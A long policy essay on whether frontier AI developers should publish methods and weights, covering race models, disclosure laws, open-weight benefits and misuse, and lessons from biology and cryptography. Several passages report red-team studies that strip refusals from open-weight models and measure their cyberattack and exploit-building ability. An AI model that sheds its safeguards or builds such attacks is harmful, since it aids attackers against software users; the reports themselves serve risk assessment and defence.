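In the model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. An example with two teams shows the effect of information. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

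If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. At that level, the benefit to a team of slightly more safety exactly equals the loss from a lower chance of winning. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team is willing to cut its safety to zero to win, so the stronger team can set its safety level only as high as its lead in capability. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

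The result is weaker evidence against disclosure than it first appears, because developers already know roughly how capable their own systems are. In the same example, if each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the average chance of disaster is also 67%, so making the information public adds no danger. With more teams or less hostility, public information can be safer or more dangerous than private information.

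A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), models races between countries. It finds that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. If everyone's capabilities were public, a developer with a nine-month lead might therefore relax and do its safety work, but one with a lead of a few weeks might do less safety work than before.

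Kokotajlo doubts that disclosure would make anyone race much harder, because he thinks rivals will be going almost as fast as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn most of what matters through espionage, and points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The espionage argument is good when the rival has a capable intelligence service, but less convincing for a smaller company, which might learn of a breakthrough only from the announcement.

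The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that if every developer had to publish its methods immediately, a new algorithm would give nobody a lasting lead, and companies would have much less reason to race to find one. Today a company may work on models whose reasoning people cannot read, even if it thinks they are dangerous, because it fears that a competitor will build them first. If all research were public, the company could see that no competitor was trying to build them, and it would gain little by trying itself.

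Publishing methods late works only if a rule requires it of every developer. A developer that published alone would help its rivals catch up. The argument therefore supports a law or treaty, but gives a single company little reason to publish on its own.

### Telling auditors and governments

A developer can partly answer the objection about rivals by showing sensitive details only to the people who need them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends giving information about internal systems to selected staff and government agencies. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues similarly propose that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and civil society.

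Developers can also disclose much about their AI systems without showing rivals how to build them. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024), Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had disagreed about a proposed AI safety law in California, agreed on four measures that would do this. A developer would announce when it first reached a major new capability, without explaining how. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, as well as its safety cases, with sensitive parts removed. Employees who report dangers would have legal protection.

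Auditors who need to know the methods are harder to accommodate, because people remember what they see. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under its three options for continued research:

| Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Everyone | About 67% |
| Researchers and auditors inside a secure site, who can go home; the public gets edited reports | About 47% |
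| Researchers and auditors who cannot leave the site or send information out | About 14% |

The plan's estimates come from people who say they are not security experts. If the estimates are roughly right, showing the methods only to auditors would protect just a fifth more of the progress than publishing everything. Most of the extra secrecy would come from confining the staff, which no AI company does now.

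Auditors also have to be independent. The companies in METR's 2026 assessment had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could remove non-public details, and it could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and that it needs good working relationships with the companies. Legal rights of access would make auditors less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

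Existing law requires only partial openness. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish. SB 53 therefore covers models that the public never sees, but the state receives the company's own summary of the risks, and the company does not have to explain how it trained the models.

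The European Union asks developers for more information about their methods. Under its AI Act, the EU's AI Office can request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, including their training methods and main design choices. A voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025, gives providers a way to comply. Developers of the most capable models who follow it give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, with a high-level account of its design and training. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, so the regulator can learn things that rivals cannot. However, these duties apply to models on the European market, and the Act generally does not cover a company's purely internal use of its own model. If a company never releases a model, neither the European rules nor SB 53 gives an independent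 assessor the right to examine it.

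## What does the evidence say about benefits and harms so far?

Bostrom expected openness to do good in the short term and harm in the long term. The evidence covers only the period up to late 2026, and most of it concerns open weights, not published methods. It shows savings for users and a sharp rise in how much open-weight models can help hackers. There is much less public evidence that anyone has been harmed.

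### What users and researchers gain

Lower cost is the easiest benefit to measure. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones of similar hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. In a second pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

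These advertised prices show what a buyer saves, but not how much of the saving comes from open weights. Openness probably helps, since any hosting company can offer an open-weight model and undercut its developer. But the open-weight models were also several months newer, and AI gets cheaper with time. A developer could also design a cheap model and sell access to it without releasing the weights.

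Estimating the value of wider use requires knowing what people would have done without open models. If a clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would otherwise have bought a closed service, it gains some privacy and saves some money. If its rules forbid sending patient records elsewhere, it might otherwise have had no AI at all, and the gain is much larger. CSET lists how much open models promote research as an unanswered question. It adds that they could also hinder research somewhat, because developers who lose customers to free models may invest less.

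Some safety research is impossible without the weights, because researchers who study a model's internal workings have to read numbers that an API does not reveal. AISI's Model Transparency team does some of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on protecting open-weight models which found that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against later harmful retraining as safeguards added after training. Counting this research as a benefit of openness is somewhat circular, since it is needed mainly because people release weights.

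Defenders also use these models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). This is the company's own count, published at the model's launch. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

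Defenders can get similar help without open weights, though. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Open weights are most useful to defenders who wouldn't have been selected by any company for such access.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication by Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, lists many more benefits. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the additional risk. However, the sentence it cites applies only to models "not capable enough to be dangerous", while the framework is about models at or near the frontier. That difference is central to the open-then-close policy.

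### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, which is what an attacker could do with it that existing tools do not allow. For example, a model that explains how to write a scam email does little harm if every scammer already has a tool that does the same.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their six-step test. The assessor describes the threat, works out how large it is without open models, looks at the existing defences, gathers evidence of what the release would add, estimates how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For scam emails, the added harm would be the messages that get past spam filters and deceive people, minus those that would have done so anyway.

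Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They found this research insufficient to determine how much risk open models added. Some researchers seemed to disagree about the danger but had examined different steps of the test.

The test has a weakness when developers apply it to one release after another, because each release becomes one of the existing tools they compare the next one with. If ten releases in a row each raise the existing risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%, even though no single developer has done anything alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar warning. So in the late stage, developers also need to know the absolute level of risk.

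### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the model refused harmful requests. This refusal rate is of limited use for open-weight models because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought the larger gpt-oss model's refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, to imitate a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have built such a model from scratch.

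They compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training hardly improved hacking ability, and neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network attack without hints.

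OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that a modified version of gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

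Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond rival open-weight models, because they did not give the rivals the same extra training. But they also used fairly simple tools and small sets of specialised training data, so a patient attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. For the biology tests, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most that an attacker could get by tricking the public version. Real attackers may have got much less from o3, because OpenAI could watch for abuse and ban them.

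The study is good evidence that this release added little risk in August 2025, but it cannot show that the next release will add as little. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that a series of releases could reach that level without any obvious jump.

### Stronger open-weight models

Hacking ability has since improved a great deal. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release in July 2026. In one test, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It completed all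 32 steps in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The network had no active defenders, and its builders had deliberately included a route for the attack, so the result applies to small, weakly protected systems. OpenAI used different simulated networks in 2025, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, it is a real change that an open-weight model can sometimes finish such an attack unaided.

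GLM-5.3, released in August, is stronger still. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

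Anthropic's verdict warrants some caution because the company competes with Z.ai, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in earlier models. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the models' safeguards barely hindered it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

Epoch AI ran an experiment closer to a real attack. Software makers often publish a security fix some time before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser by itself, using about $1,000 of computing. A malicious website could have used these attacks to steal files from anyone who visited it with one of those versions.

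A Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that the model needed 12 to 48 hours to develop the attacks. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch AI spent about $100,000. Epoch AI reported a flaw the attacks depended on to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it, so the experiment also helped defenders.

Skilled attackers could already exploit the delay in delivering fixes, a known weakness. The marginal risk of the release is that it makes such attacks cheaper and opens them to people with less skill. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced attackers, since running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The $1,000 figure weakens that argument, at least for someone who can rent the model from a hosting company.

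In biology, the concern extends beyond chatbots to specialised tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools therefore has high potential for misuse and is fully open source. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards. These figures don't measure how often people have actually misused the tools.

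### Recorded misuse

Companies have documented criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks, and there are many known cases of AI-generated scams and blackmail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that there is limited systematic data on how common or severe such scams are. Many cases involve closed models. For example, Semafor, relaying a *New York Times* report, describes Boko Haram militants in Nigeria using mostly closed AI to plan attacks.

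Cases like this show that keeping weights secret does not prevent misuse, but not that open-weight models are misused less. A company that runs a closed model can find an abuser in its logs and publish a report, while the developer of an open-weight model has no such logs. Public records therefore probably understate open-weight models' share of misuse, and nobody knows by how much.

Modified models are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face has removed one advertised for cyberattacks. Some people who download such models just want an assistant that refuses less often, so the number measures supply rather than misuse.

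People on both sides could test their predictions against the release of GLM-5.3. A little over a month later, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that there was little public sign of change. He thought that even a leak of Claude Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a disaster.

A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", then strained the specialists who respond to attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make, although he thought the word suited people who, like him, had already expected a difficult period.

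A surge in disclosures of flaws is ambiguous evidence. It may mean that the defence is working, because defenders report flaws to get them fixed. But attackers may be finding the same flaws, and either side may be using closed models. Investigators would have to learn which model an attacker used before they could blame open weights.

There is even less evidence about the most severe harms. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treated the first major terrorist attack with AI as still to come and made nine falsifiable predictions. The absence of such an attack so far is only mildly reassuring. If open-weight models created a 5% chance of one every year, there would still be an 86% chance of three years without one. Experience with weaker models is also a poor guide to what people could do with much stronger ones.

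### A closer race

Misuse has victims to count, even if it is hard to connect them with a particular model. Bostrom's main concern is that a closer race will make developers skip safety work, which would cause almost no harm that anyone could count until something went wrong. Measuring this effect would require knowing how much more careful the leading developer would have been with a larger lead, and how much of its rivals' progress came from openness.

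Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because there is "no substantial evidence" that open weights make it worse than closed release does. They also leave out systemic risks, and promise to add both if evidence appears. This is reasonable for a list of observed dangers, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss Bostrom's argument, which concerns a stage of AI development that has not arrived. Comparing open and closed releases of one model would also miss any effect that openness has by changing how other developers behave.

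There are signs that openness helps rivals catch up. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States. But rivals can also catch up by copying closed models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from two closed American models by training it on their outputs, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, some of the narrowing would have happened even if no American company had published a method or released any weights.

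How developers respond to close competition is also unclear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American companies were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. This suggests that competition had not yet removed all restraint. However, a company can delay a release while still developing the model and using it internally, so the delays do not show that these companies would pause development, which is what Bostrom's argument is about.

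Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a rare example of how a developer uses a lead. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but limited access, partly to give defenders a head start. About four months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building complete cyberattacks. The defenders' 10,000 discoveries suggest that even a few months can be valuable. But the defenders were repairing ordinary software, which many teams can do at once. In Bostrom's example, the developer needs six months to finish the controls on the AI itself, so a four-month lead would not be enough.

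## What can no longer be undone after publication or release?

While Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview on its own machines, it could change who had access or switch the model off at any time. Z.ai gave up both options for GLM-5.3 when it released the weights for download. Developers who follow the open-then-close policy make many such releases while their systems are weak. The policy works only if developers can reverse their effects later or will never need to.

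### Weights and the models people build from them

AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses control of the model and can no longer repair its safeguards when someone finds a way around them. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit to users, because the developer cannot alter or discontinue the model they have.

Meta lost control of the weights of its first Llama model without choosing to publish them. In February 2023 it offered them to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anybody download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), links each major open-weight model to a copy on Hugging Face. The links for later Llama models lead to Meta's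 account, but the link for the first leads to an account called "huggyllama". Giving weights to many people under conditions can therefore have much the same result as publishing them.

The loss of control mattered little in the long run because the model was weak. The largest version of its successor, Llama 2, scores 113 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152, so an attacker today would have little reason to use the 2023 model. Developers can't recall a weak model, but they will rarely want to unless it turns out to be stronger than they thought, perhaps because someone finds a better way to train it further or connects it to new tools.

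People also build new models from released weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as a derivative if its makers took another model's weights and trained them further, compressed them or merged them with others. Copying only the design or code doesn't count. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, in a report that Constellation Research quotes. That was 4.7 times the number for Llama, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

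Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that in mid-2025 about 113,000 models used Qwen as their base and more than 200,000 carried a Qwen label. Alibaba's own count is more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). A looser definition, such as counting every model with a Qwen label, could explain much of the difference.

Hardly anyone uses most of these models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that 85.6% of the public models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. If Qwen's derivatives are typical, about 22,000 of the 151,448 have been downloaded at least 200 times. The number of derivatives therefore greatly overstates how much people depend on Qwen, though a single obscure derivative would be enough for someone who wanted to misuse it.

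Derivatives are also hard to trace. If Alibaba discovered a dangerous flaw in a Qwen model, it could publish a warning and a corrected version, but it couldn't find every model that had inherited the flaw. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that the recorded ancestry of such models relies on what their makers say, which nobody can verify. The paper presents a way to infer a model's parent from its behaviour. In tests on 25 family trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, but only when the researchers could use examples from the derivatives' training data, which an outside investigator would often lack.

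### Methods, tools and skills

A developer can't recall a published method. The damage usually fades as better methods replace the published one, and the developer can still keep its newer methods secret. But some methods last, such as the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and developers still use. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which paper will matter for a decade, so a laboratory that publishes everything while AI systems are weak will occasionally publish something it later wishes it had kept secret.

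Software tools are somewhat easier to take back. Bostrom noted that the large companies had open-sourced the platforms researchers use to build machine-learning systems. A company can put the next version under a stricter licence or stop maintaining the tool. Users can generally keep the version they have, but it will gradually stop working well with new chips and models unless somebody else maintains it.

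Third parties often compress released models and prepare them for further training. Unsloth, a community account that does this, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August count. Groups like this make later releases more consequential. The people who obtained the first Llama weights in 2023 had to work out how to run them on ordinary computers, but if a dangerous model leaked in 2027, the people who downloaded it would already have the software to run, compress and retrain it.

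Users would also still have the skills they have learned, which no developer can make them forget. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users in 2025. A laboratory can require its own staff to keep secrets, but Bostrom lists the movement of staff and interns between companies as another important way that ideas spread. Many of the people with these skills work on defence or safety, though, so the spread of skills is not simply a drawback of early openness.

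### Users who expect the next release

A company that has built a product on an open-weight model can keep running it after the developer stops releasing weights. But it doesn't get the next version, so its product falls behind those of competitors with newer models. Many companies are in this position. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. If the Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the American companies would have good reason to protest or look for another supplier.

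Bostrom calls this kind of effect lock-in. He mentions both a culture of openness that could carry over to very advanced AI and commitments that developers can't easily drop. A developer that stopped being open would disappoint its customers, lose researchers who had joined in order to publish, and face accusations of breaking its word. These problems would be worse the more successful its early openness had been.

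Lock-in would do harm by keeping developers open at the stage when a closer race is most dangerous. But Bostrom also sees a benefit, because developers who expect to share in the results of advanced AI even if a rival builds it first have less reason to put speed before safety and can cooperate more easily. They will expect this only if the rival would find it hard to stop sharing. The open-then-close policy needs developers who can stop easily, so it gives up much of this benefit.

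Alibaba's behaviour suggests that lock-in is fairly weak so far. Its models have more derivatives than any other developer's, yet Epoch AI lists two of its stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an API. Alibaba still releases smaller models, and 凤凰网 reports that one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, gained popularity faster in its first month than any earlier model on Hugging Face. A developer can apparently close its best models without losing its following if it keeps releasing others. Keeping that following would probably be harder if the developer closed everything at short notice, as the final stage might require.

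### The case for starting closed

Bostrom's argument for starting closed, in note 25 of his article, depends on opening being easier than closing. He gives no figures, but a small example shows when keeping the option to open later is valuable enough to justify waiting.

Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model proves dangerous in the second period and does a harm of 20 instead. Releasing it now has an expected value of 1 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.1. A developer that waits gets nothing in the first period, learns whether the model is dangerous, and releases it only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.9.

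| Harm if the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the expected harm, so it is better whenever the chance of danger multiplied by the harm is more than 1. The harm has to exceed 10 if the chance is 10%, or 100 if the chance is 1%. For a model that is almost certainly harmless, the same reasoning supports releasing it at once, as under the open-then-close policy. An argument for starting closed even then would have to include the harm from lock-in, since an early release might make a later, more dangerous one harder to refuse.

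The biggest problem with the argument, shown in the last column of the table, is that a developer that leaves a model unused may learn nothing about it, because many dangers appear only when large numbers of people try things the developer never thought of. In the second period, the developer must then choose between never releasing the model and releasing it without knowing whether it is dangerous. Waiting is still slightly better when the harm is 20. When the harm is between 10 and 19, waiting is right only if the developer learns whether the model is dangerous.

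Developers can learn something by testing a model themselves, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as it could. They can also let people use the model through a hosted service, which they can withdraw. Suppose a hosted service does no harm in the first period, reveals any danger, and delivers 0.6 of the benefit of an open release. Starting with the service and releasing the weights later if they prove safe is then worth 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, which is better than releasing them immediately, even when the harm is only 5. Bostrom's note therefore supports starting with hosted access more strongly than secrecy. Hosted use might still not reveal dangers that appear only after people retrain the weights.

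The example also leaves out anything early users do to make the second period safer, such as finding and fixing flaws in software. And it assumes that a closed developer will release the weights once it knows the model is safe. Uploading them is technically easy, but a company that earns its money by selling access has a strong reason not to. OpenAI, for example, released no open-weight language models in the six years between GPT-2 and gpt-oss.

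### How soon do closed capabilities reappear?

A developer that waits also has to consider what others will release in the meantime. Raschka measured how long open-weight models take to catch up by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no open-weight model had surpassed it, and it was 93 days behind. Several other leading releases since 2024 lagged by about two to six months, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Amazon's Ergo at 175.

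Epoch AI's latest general estimate is that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If catching up requires a higher score, the average lag is six months.

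The true lag is probably longer than these averages. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. All these figures also leave out models that companies keep for internal use. If the reports of much stronger internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI are right, the best open-weight model is further behind the best existing model than these figures show.

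In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months in October. They report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the apparent difference between the July and October estimates may mean little.

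Capable models also get cheaper to run. In August 2025, a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. If that pattern continues, many home computers could have capabilities by the end of 2027 that only a few companies have today.

### What withholding achieves when the lag is short

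Suppose that in the two-period example, another developer has a chance *q* of releasing an equally capable model in the second period without checking whether it is dangerous. With a harm of 20, waiting is then worth 0.9 − 2*q*, counting the effects on everyone. At *q* = 25%, waiting is worth 0.4, still better than the −0.1 from releasing now. At 50%, waiting and releasing now are worth the same. If the other release is certain, waiting is worth −1.1, because people lose the first period's benefit and face the same risk afterwards. If each period lasts a year, the measured lags suggest that *q* is close to 100% for a model at today's public frontier.

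Withholding then only delays the danger, and how much the delay helps depends on how people use it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. In the example, even if someone else is certain to release the model, waiting is better than releasing now if defenders can use the first period to cut the harm from 20 to less than 10. A developer that withholds a model without helping anyone prepare achieves much less.

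A lead of a few months could mean a larger gap in capability if AI progress speeds up. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of the tasks they can complete, which means the leading closed model can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the leading closed model could complete tasks about three times as long.

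A short lag also means that users lose less when a developer withholds a model's weights, because they can expect an equally good open-weight model from someone else before long. Any one release therefore tends to do less good or harm than its supporters and critics suppose. The main exception is a release by the leader. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, people could download a model they might otherwise have waited several months for.

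The lag is short partly because a few companies, most of them Chinese, choose to release their best models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the Chinese companies had not released their weights, the lag would have been about six months instead of three. It might have been even longer, since many American developers start from Chinese models.

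## How have other sciences moved from openness to restriction?

Biologists and cryptographers have also had to decide whether to keep sharing dangerous knowledge, sometimes while a government tried to decide for them. Four cases since the 1970s show how a science can move from openness toward restriction. In most of them, scientists or officials improvised after someone had already done the worrying research, and none followed a plan like the open-then-close policy.

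### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford reported the first such molecule in late 1972 (Lukiw, 2023, *A tribute to Dr. Paul Berg*). It combined DNA from a bacterium with SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. Berg's colleagues were already uneasy about this work. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 when about eighty people argued over the hazards of genetic engineering.

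In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one put genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into such DNA. The signers feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, the letter asked only that scientists not undertake them lightly. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed a practical way to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria, also signed, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

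The pause was to last until an international conference could assess the risks. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced most of the pause with rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes the main principle as matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk of the experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as experience suggested the risks were lower than people had feared.

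The full pause therefore lasted about seven months. The signatories gave up certain experiments but did not try to suppress any method, and anyone could still read Berg's 1972 paper. Less risky experiments continued, so scientists kept learning about the danger, unlike a developer that waits but learns nothing.

### Cryptography

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the mid-1970s it lost its near-monopoly on advanced cryptography, the science of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key.

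*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains why published research concerned the NSA. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. Published research could also shorten the life of American equipment, some of which dated from soon after the Second World War. The NSA was designing new equipment to last until 2030.

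In 1977 an NSA employee wrote from his home address to warn the organisers of a conference that its cryptography papers might break arms-export law. The NSA's director later denied that the agency was behind the letter. The conference went ahead, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would give the presenters legal backing. Hellman had earlier tried to avoid sensitive subjects, but NSA staff would not tell him which subjects were sensitive.

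The government then used patent law to impose secrecy. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received an order to keep it secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government withdrew Davida's order within about two months and the engineers' order a few months later.

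In 1980 the NSA objected to two research proposals submitted to the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, and offered to discuss funding them itself. The foundation funded both. One grant required the researcher to wait up to 60 days before publishing anything that might need classification, so that officials could review it. The NSA also asked Congress for a law restricting publication but did not get one, according to The Encryption Compendium.

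A committee of academics and the NSA's general counsel proposed voluntary review, in which researchers would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal but could ignore its advice. The committee rejected compulsory review partly because its members lacked security clearance and so could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Davida, also a member, opposed any restraint and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

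By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the researchers. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. But the field's biggest recent breakthrough, public-key cryptography, had appeared before the system existed.

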